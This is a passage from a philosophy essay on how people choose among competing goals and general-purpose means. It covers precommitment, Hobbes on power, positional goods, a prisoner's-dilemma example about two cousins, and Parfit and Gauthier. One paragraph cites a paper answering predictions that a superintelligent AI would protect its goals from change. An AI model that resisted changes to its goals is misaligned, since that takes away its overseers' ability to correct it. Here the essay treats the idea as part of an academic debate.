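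To settle Dahlia's case, we would need to know how much fulfillment of one value makes up for the neglect of several others. The planner's choice between the novel and the legislature raises the same question. We can use Tiberius's theory to rule out combinations of values that don't fit together and to find ones that require less sacrifice, but we can't use it to choose between incommensurable values.

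### Closing options on purpose

Having more options can make the planner worse off if they take time to maintain, though it hasn't in the cases so far. To stay eligible for office while writing the novel, she has to go to party meetings, raise money and be nice to donors. Suppose this takes 45 of her 100 units, leaving 55 for a novel that needs 60. She would do better to resign from the party, and she might do so publicly so that people stop asking her to run.

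A vocation can work the same way. A monk who kept up a trade, a savings account and the possibility of marriage would have little time for prayer. His vow lets him give these up. Buchanan would object that the monk may someday want to revise his ends, and the vow would indeed make that harder. But keeping his other options open might leave him unable to achieve the end he has now.

People also close off options to guard against temptation. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without following them to his death, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster used this story to explain how people who expect to act irrationally can protect themselves in advance. The gambler could similarly ask the casinos to ban him, which would leave him fewer options tonight but a better chance of paying his debts this year. The economist Thomas Schelling described a harsher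 method. A clinic in Denver let people addicted to cocaine write a letter confessing their drug use, which the clinic would send if they failed a test. A doctor might address his letter to the board that could take away his license.

Schelling also pointed out that giving up an option can make other people willing to cooperate. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he noted that companies benefit from being open to lawsuits, because nobody would lend to a borrower they couldn't sue. Being open to lawsuits therefore helps with almost any goal that requires borrowing. Marriage may work partly the same way, since people will move abroad or give up a job for someone who has made leaving hard for themselves.

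All these cases break Kreps's assumption that a set of options is always at least as good as any part of it. They show that we can't judge a way of living by how many options it leaves open at any particular time. They don't show that general ability is bad, because the gambler who gets himself banned has fewer places to go on a Friday night but is trying to become able to do more over the year as a whole.

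### When the goals themselves change

Choosing between goals is even harder when the choice will change what a person wants. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have a chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say they love it but that no human could understand what it is like. You can't imagine life as a vampire well enough to decide whether you would like it, and becoming one would also change what you like. Paul thinks having a first child is similar.

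Suppose the planner doesn't want children now and would be content without them. If she had a child, she would love it and be horrified at the thought of having written a novel instead. Each life looks better to the person who would be living it. Paul suggests choosing partly by whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. This may help someone who is curious, but it helps less if she is curious about both lives and has time for only one.

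Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that being rational in choosing means doesn't require people to try to keep their goals, even though someone who stops wanting to write a novel is unlikely to finish it. They were responding to predictions that a superintelligent AI would protect its goals from change, but their argument applies to any rational agent. It depends on a distinction between choosing suitable means to an end and having good reasons for the end itself. They argue that someone who abandons a goal doesn't fail to take the means to any goal they have, because the abandoned goal is no longer theirs.

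In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic describes Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. According to Southan and colleagues, she can leave the button alone without being irrational about means, because she paints as planned on the first day and no longer wants a blue wall on the second. The critic replies that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she keeps the goal.

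Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually makes a person more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it can be rational. He claims only that giving it up isn't irrational. He thinks a failure that a person foresees doesn't count against them if they will no longer have the goal.

Who is right seems to depend on the goal. In Schmidtz's example, if Ulysses expected the Sirens to take away his desire for broccoli, he would just plan to eat something else. But if he thought they would take away his desire to survive, he would have himself tied to the mast, because he wants to survive regardless of how he will feel about it later. If Marian wants a blue wall only because she expects to enjoy looking at it, she can let that goal go, as Ulysses can with broccoli. If she promised her dying mother a blue wall, she probably wants it to be blue whether or not she still cares tomorrow, and then she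 should press the button. A father who loves his daughter would likewise refuse a pill that made him stop caring about her, even if it made him perfectly content.

The planner can use this distinction. If she wants to write the novel only for as long as she feels like writing it, she can drop it for politics and lose nothing that matters to her now. If she wants the book to exist because it tells her grandmother's story, she can see in advance that dropping it would sacrifice something that matters to her now, even if she won't mind later.

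### Whether conflict makes people unhappy

Robert Emmons and Laura King (1988) ran two studies, each with fewer than 50 participants, on whether people with conflicting goals are worse off. They asked students to list what they typically tried to do and to rate how much success at each aim interfered with the others. Students whose aims conflicted more reported more depression, bad moods and physical complaints. Students also tended to think more about conflicting aims and act on them less.

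A meta-analysis of later results by Gray, Ozer and Rosenthal (2017) found that goal conflict had a correlation of about 0.3 with distress and about −0.2 with positive outcomes such as life satisfaction. These are averages across studies that measured conflict in different ways. *Goal conflict and well-being* (Kelly, Mansell and Wood, 2015) compared the evidence on several related problems and found it weakest for conflict between goals and stronger for ambivalence, meaning mixed feelings about a single goal.

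We also don't know how much of the unhappiness comes from the conflict. University of Exeter's *Goal conflict linked to psychological distress* reports that in a survey of more than 200 young adults, both conflict and ambivalence were associated with symptoms of anxiety and depression. Neither predicted that the symptoms would get worse over the next month. A month is a short time, but the result fits the possibility that depression makes goals harder to combine, since someone who is exhausted has fewer than 100 units.

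Conflict can also be a sign that a person cares about several good things. If the planner lost interest in politics, books and children, her goals would no longer conflict, but she would not obviously be better off.

### Skill in reconciling goals

Some people are much better than others at combining their goals. They notice when work on one goal can serve another, put off what can wait, settle for a less demanding version of what they value, and give up on things soon enough. The planner's friend is good at this, so she can do more with 95 units than someone else can with 110. This skill can reasonably be called a general-purpose means, because it helps with almost any set of goals that compete for time. The monk needs it too when the bell rings for prayer while an old man in the infirmary is calling for him, because he has to decide which can wait.

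*Goal adjustment capacities and health* (2017), a meta-analysis of people's capacity to let go of goals and take up new ones, provides a little evidence on part of this skill. The capacity to take up new goals had a correlation of roughly 0.17 with psychological health and 0.07 with physical health. Among people at risk of depression, those better at taking up new goals had fewer symptoms, with a correlation of about 0.21, while those better at letting go had very slightly more symptoms. This fits Schmidtz's view that people need something to live for, although being well may also make it easier to take up new goals.

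Someone with only one goal has little use for the skill of balancing conflicting goals. Schmidtz mentions the mathematician Paul Erdős, who had no wife, children, hobbies or home and published around 1,500 papers. Even people who need the skill can't use it to find out which goals deserve a place in their lives. The loan shark, for example, might be excellent at arranging his violent work so that he never misses his daughter's piano recitals.

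## When one person's gain in ability is another's loss

Goals conflict between people as well as within one life. If two candidates want the same seat in the legislature, anything that improves one candidate's chances reduces the other's. So a trait or resource that helps one person may do nothing for people in general if everyone has it. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes built much of his political theory on this problem. He thought people could solve it by reasoning about means, even if they never agreed about ends.

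### Hobbes on power

Hobbes called general ability "power." In *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*, a chapter of his *Leviathan* (1651), he defined it as a person's "present means" of getting some future thing that seems good to them. Some power is natural ability, such as strength, prudence and eloquence. People acquire the rest, such as riches, reputation and friends, through these abilities or luck, and then use it to acquire more. He compared the growth of power to the motion of a heavy object, which goes faster the further it goes.

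In the next chapter, *Of the Difference of Manners*, Hobbes denied that there is any highest good for everyone to aim at. People get one thing they want and then want another, and he thought that someone with no desires left could no more live than someone whose senses had stopped. He therefore saw happiness as continued success, and thought people want above all to "assure forever the way" to whatever they will desire next. General ability matters more here than in most theories because people can't list their future desires in advance.

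Hobbes thought that people never stop seeking power, and only partly out of greed. A farmer may have all the land she wants, but her neighbors could join forces and take it, so she needs more power just to keep what she has. Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that nobody is strong enough to ignore such threats, since the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. The safest plan is therefore to overpower others before they attack. Some people also enjoy conquest for its own sake, which forces even those who would happily live "within modest bounds" to seek more power in self-defense.

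Hobbes went further in an earlier book, *The Elements of Law* (1640). He wrote that because one man's power resists another's, power is simply "the excess of the power of one above that of another," and equal powers cancel out. Miyasaki also finds this idea of power as superiority in Nietzsche. It fits a lawsuit or a war, but not most of what people do with their abilities.

### From different goals to peace

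Hobbes thought that without a government strong enough to keep order, nobody would farm, because somebody else might take the harvest. There would be no trade, building or learning either. A planner, a novelist and a monk would all find it hard to get anything done. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he argued that they should all therefore accept a set of rules.

1. People call things good when they want them, and they want different things.
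2. As long as each person acts only on their own wants and nothing restrains them, they are at war.
3. In a war, nobody can count on staying alive or achieving their goals.
4. So everyone can agree that peace is good.
5. So everyone can agree that the means to peace are good. These include justice, gratitude, modesty, fairness and mercy.

Hobbes made what is probably the boldest attempt to derive shared rules of conduct from means-end reasoning alone. His argument requires only that people want to stay alive and get things done, whereas Gewirth's argument for rights requires each person to accept that other people's needs create claims like their own. Hobbes called his rules "theorems" about what keeps people safe, rather than laws in the strict sense. He thought reason also forbids drunkenness and other kinds of intemperance, because they destroy people, so he could have told the gambler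 to stop. But he set such cases aside because they ruin individuals without threatening the peace.

The rules depend on what other people do. Hobbes said that a person should give up the freedom to do whatever they like only if others do the same, because someone who was modest and kept every promise where nobody else did would become prey to others.

Step 4 is weaker than Hobbes made it sound, and some of his own remarks count against it. He observed that poor, tough men and men who want military command tend to keep wars going, since there is no better way "to mend an ill game" than "causing a new shuffle." Our gambler, who is deep in debt, might welcome a revolution for the same reason. Hobbes also thought that most people would rather risk their lives than go without revenge. So peace, like the other general-purpose means, helps with nearly any goal, but a military commander with no other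 trade may be better off without it.

### Means that compete and means that don't

Hobbes tended to treat all power as if it were like weapons. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch distinguished two kinds of goods. Factories can keep producing more shoes with less work, but nobody can produce more seafront or paintings by Rembrandt, and a company needs only a few people at the top. Hirsch called goods of the second kind positional.

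Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, explains that philosophers now usually use "positional good" in a slightly different sense from Hirsch's. They follow Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who call a good positional if its worth to a person depends on how much of it they have compared with others. People often use goods that are positional in this sense to compete for goods that are positional in Hirsch's. Tyssedal's example is a society with ten people and three attractive jobs, which go to the three people with the most education. If all ten study for two more years, the same three people get the same three jobs, two years later.

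Hirsch compared competition like this to a crowd at a parade, and Shaharit's *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016) takes its title from his remark. Suppose forty equally capable planners run for mayor of one town, and each spends 60 units of free time campaigning. Each has a one in forty chance of winning. If they all agreed to spend only 10 units, their chances would be the same, and together they would have 2,000 more units for children, novels and helping the poor.

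Making the planner less able would not necessarily help the gambler. Brighouse and Swift argue that reducing the largest shares of a positional good benefits people with smaller shares in some respect. Tyssedal replies that if everyone in the example had the same education, there would still be only three attractive jobs, and employers would have to choose some other way, which might favor the same people as before.

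One person's gain in health, knowledge or self-control usually doesn't reduce other people's abilities, and it often helps them. Someone who avoids an infectious disease can't pass it on. Literacy is more useful when other people can read what one writes. A neighbor with more self-control is less likely to start a fight. But Brighouse and Swift point out that healthy people have an advantage over sick people in competing for jobs, so they call health a "latent" positional good. Self-control can also give one candidate for mayor an advantage over another by helping them stay calm in a debate.

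It therefore seems better to sort the uses of a means than the means themselves. Money can buy antibiotics that cure an infection whatever the neighbors earn, but it helps someone bidding for a house by the sea only if they can offer more than everyone else.

Tarsney makes a similar point about power in general. Suppose some friends are ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested something else, the others would defer. Each can then ensure any result, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at once. This shows that power isn't rivalrous by nature. But Tarsney adds that it must be at least partly rivalrous among people who want different things and won't give way. If one friend insists on anchovies and another insists on none, they can't both have the power to get what they want.

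### Other people's pay

Shaharit's article quotes the claim that people become happier when they grow richer than others, but that Western societies as a whole have not become happier by growing richer. Economists still argue about whether the claim about whole societies is true, but there is good evidence that other people's incomes affect people's happiness.

In *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), Erzo Luttmer combined a survey of American households with data on earnings in their local areas. Among people with the same income, those whose neighbors earned more were less happy. A rise in neighbors' earnings was associated with roughly as large a drop in happiness as a similar fall in a person's own income. If that is right, a raise for everyone in a neighborhood would leave its residents about as happy as before.

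People choose where to live, which makes Luttmer's results harder to interpret. David Card and colleagues avoided this problem in *Inequality at Work* (2012) by telling a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. Those who earned less than the typical person in their department and type of job became less satisfied and more likely to say they would look for another job. Those who earned more did not become more satisfied, so no gain offset the loss.

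In a 1998 survey, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 people at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year and others $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and others $200,000. About half chose the lower salary. Far fewer chose less vacation time in order to have more than others, which suggests that people care about rank much more for some goods than for others.

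These studies are about how people feel, not what they can do. An employee who learns that her colleague earns more can still buy everything she could buy the day before. So relative income is a stronger objection to the claim that money makes people's lives go better than to the claim that it helps them achieve their goals.

### Two cousins and a spring

Competition can also reduce what people are able to do. Suppose two cousins who have never met, Ruth and Vera, inherit a spring together. Ruth wants to fund a clinic and Vera wants to make a film. Each has $50,000, and the spring will produce $60,000 worth of water this year before it dries up. Either cousin can hire a lawyer for $20,000 to try to get control of it. If only one hires a lawyer, she gets all the water. If both or neither do, they split it equally. Each has to decide without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how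 much each would have left for her project.

| | Vera shares | Vera hires a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth shares** | Ruth $80,000, Vera $80,000 | Ruth $50,000, Vera $90,000 |
| **Ruth hires a lawyer** | Ruth $90,000, Vera $50,000 | Ruth $60,000, Vera $60,000 |

Whether Vera shares or hires a lawyer, Ruth gets $10,000 more by hiring a lawyer to seek control than by sharing. The same is true for Vera. But if both hire lawyers, each ends up with $20,000 less than if both had shared. This holds even though one wants a clinic and the other a film, since money is useful for both.

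Fear can produce the same result between people who aren't greedy. Suppose taking all the water from a cousin who was willing to share would make Ruth so ashamed that it would feel like losing $20,000. She would then do better by sharing if Vera shares ($80,000 rather than $70,000), but she would still do better by hiring a lawyer if Vera hires one ($60,000 rather than $50,000). She should therefore hire one if she thinks Vera is more likely than not to do so. If Vera feels the same shame and has the same suspicion, they end up in court even though both would rather share. This is the situation of Hobbes's modest people, who arm themselves because they can't be sure about anyone else.

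Hobbes's solution was a government that punishes people who break agreements, with a penalty "greater than the benefit they expect by the breach." In this example, any fine above $10,000 for hiring a lawyer would be enough. With a $15,000 fine, hiring a lawyer would leave Ruth with $75,000 instead of $80,000 if Vera shared, and with $45,000 instead of $50,000 if Vera didn't. Neither cousin would then hire a lawyer, so neither would pay the fine.

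### "We do better, but each does worse"

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if each person in a group achieves the aims it gives them less well when everyone successfully follows it than when nobody does. The theory that each person should do what is best for themselves is self-defeating in this way in cases like the cousins'.

Parfit thinks true two-person cases are rare, because people usually meet again and can return a favor or take revenge. Cases with many people are very common. When the sea is overfished, each fisherman does better by trying to catch more, but all of them do worse if they all try. Each commuter gets to work faster by car, but if everyone drives, they all arrive later than if they had all taken the bus. One fisherman's restraint has almost no effect on what thousands of others do, so he can't expect them to repay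 it.

Parfit denies that the self-interest theory refutes itself. If both cousins share, he would say, "We do better, but each does worse," because each could have had $10,000 more by hiring a lawyer. The theory is about how each person can do best for herself, not how the cousins should act together, and Ruth does best for herself by hiring a lawyer. If people used the theory to choose a code to teach in schools, however, they would choose a code other than the theory itself.

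Parents who put their own children first can run into the same problem. Parfit imagines two parents who can't communicate, each of whom can either save their own child from some harm or save the other's child from a somewhat greater one. If each saves their own, both children suffer the greater harm. So ordinary morality, which tells parents to give priority to their own children, can be collectively self-defeating. Parfit thinks this is a good reason to revise it. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, argues that every interesting kind of norm, including morality, is collectively self-defeating in some cases. If so, being self-defeating in some cases can't be a decisive objection to the argument from usefulness.

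Parfit also raises a difficulty for anyone who wants to consider only their own interests. If the planner asks why she should care about other people's goals, which aren't hers, someone like Foot's young smoker, who cares only about the present, can ask why the planner should save for goals she doesn't have yet.

### The Fool and the cheat

Hobbes considered an objector he called the Fool, who admits that breaking an agreement is unjust but asks why it should be unreasonable if it benefits the person who breaks it. The Fool's main example is a man who breaks an agreement to win a kingdom, after which nobody has the power to punish him.

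Hobbes gave two answers. One is that a reckless act doesn't become reasonable because it happens to turn out well. The other is that nobody can survive without allies. A man who declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can join a group only if its members make a mistake, and he can't sensibly rely on that mistake to survive.

But a clever Fool wouldn't declare anything. Like the second shopkeeper in the discussion of Foot, he would keep his word until the stakes were high enough to make breaking it worthwhile. Swindlers regularly rely on other people's mistakes, and some of them prosper for the rest of their lives.

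In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to improve on Hobbes's reply. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, the main argument is that people do best by acquiring a disposition to act morally toward others who share it, because this gets them as much of what they want as they can realistically hope for. Once they have the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Gauthier called such people constrained maximizers. They will still hire a lawyer if they expect the other person to hire one. The argument takes people's preferences as given, so it is meant to apply whether someone wants a clinic or a film.

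How well this works depends on how easily people can tell who will cooperate. Suppose many pairs of strangers face the cousins' choice. Cooperators always recognize each other and share. Cheats always hire a lawyer, and they sometimes pass for cooperators. When they do, the cooperator shares and loses the water. When a cooperator sees through a cheat, both hire lawyers.

| Share of people who are cooperators | Cooperators do better than cheats if cheats fool them less than |
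|---|---|
| 10% | 17% of the time |
| 50% | 50% of the time |
| 90% | 64% of the time |

In a town where half the people are cooperators, cooperating is the better policy if cooperators catch more than half of the cheats. That seems plausible in a small town where people talk, but much less likely online, where a cheat can change names every week. Even where cooperating is the better policy on average, an unusually good liar may still do better by cheating.

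Gauthier's last step is also doubtful. It may be useful to be the sort of person who shares, but if Ruth knows that Vera has already decided to share, Ruth would get $10,000 more by hiring a lawyer. Gauthier has to reply that a good reason to acquire a disposition is also a good reason to act on it, and the same assumption caused trouble for Foot's early defense of justice. Gauthier later gave up constrained maximization and argued that rational people look for an outcome that is good for everyone involved. This avoids the difficulty, but it builds cooperation into the definition of rationality.

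Very strong people raise a different problem. Suppose Vera's lawyer is so good that Vera would get $55,000 of the water even if Ruth hired one too. Hiring a lawyer would leave Ruth with $35,000, so she does better to give up and keep her $50,000. Vera then ends up with $90,000, so she has no reason to accept an equal split. They could still both gain by avoiding lawyers, but only if Vera got more than $40,000 of the water, leaving Ruth less than $20,000. If people derive their rules from what helps each of them, the rules will favor whoever could do best without them. Someone too ill to help or threaten anyone might get nothing.

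Hobbes saw part of this problem. He thought that even if some people are naturally superior, they have to treat others as equals, because people who think of themselves as equals won't make peace on any other terms. Ruth might spend her last dollar on a lawyer before accepting an insulting offer, and if Vera knows this, she has a reason to be fair. But this reason protects only people who are proud enough to fight and able to do some harm.

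A disposition to cooperate still helps with a very wide range of goals. The monk needs the other monks to do their share, and even the loan shark needs partners who won't steal from him. The disposition is less useful to someone whose main goal is to ruin another person, since there may be nothing the two could agree on.

### Advice for one person and advice for everyone

A father can sensibly tell his daughter to finish first in her class, because it will help her with most things she might want later. But it makes no sense for a teacher to give all thirty pupils this advice, since 29 of them will fail however hard they work. The teacher can tell them all to learn to read well, look after their health and keep their promises. If they do, each pupil gains something, and most gain more because the others do too.

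Step 5 of the argument from usefulness, that it is better to live in a way that builds general ability, doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of advice. It applies to each life separately, and by that standard the best position in the cousins' table is to hire a lawyer while the other cousin shares. If Vera is the one who does this, she has more money than under any other outcome, and can do more with it whatever she decides she wants. But she couldn't recommend her policy to Ruth, because it gets Vera $90,000 only if Ruth doesn't follow it.
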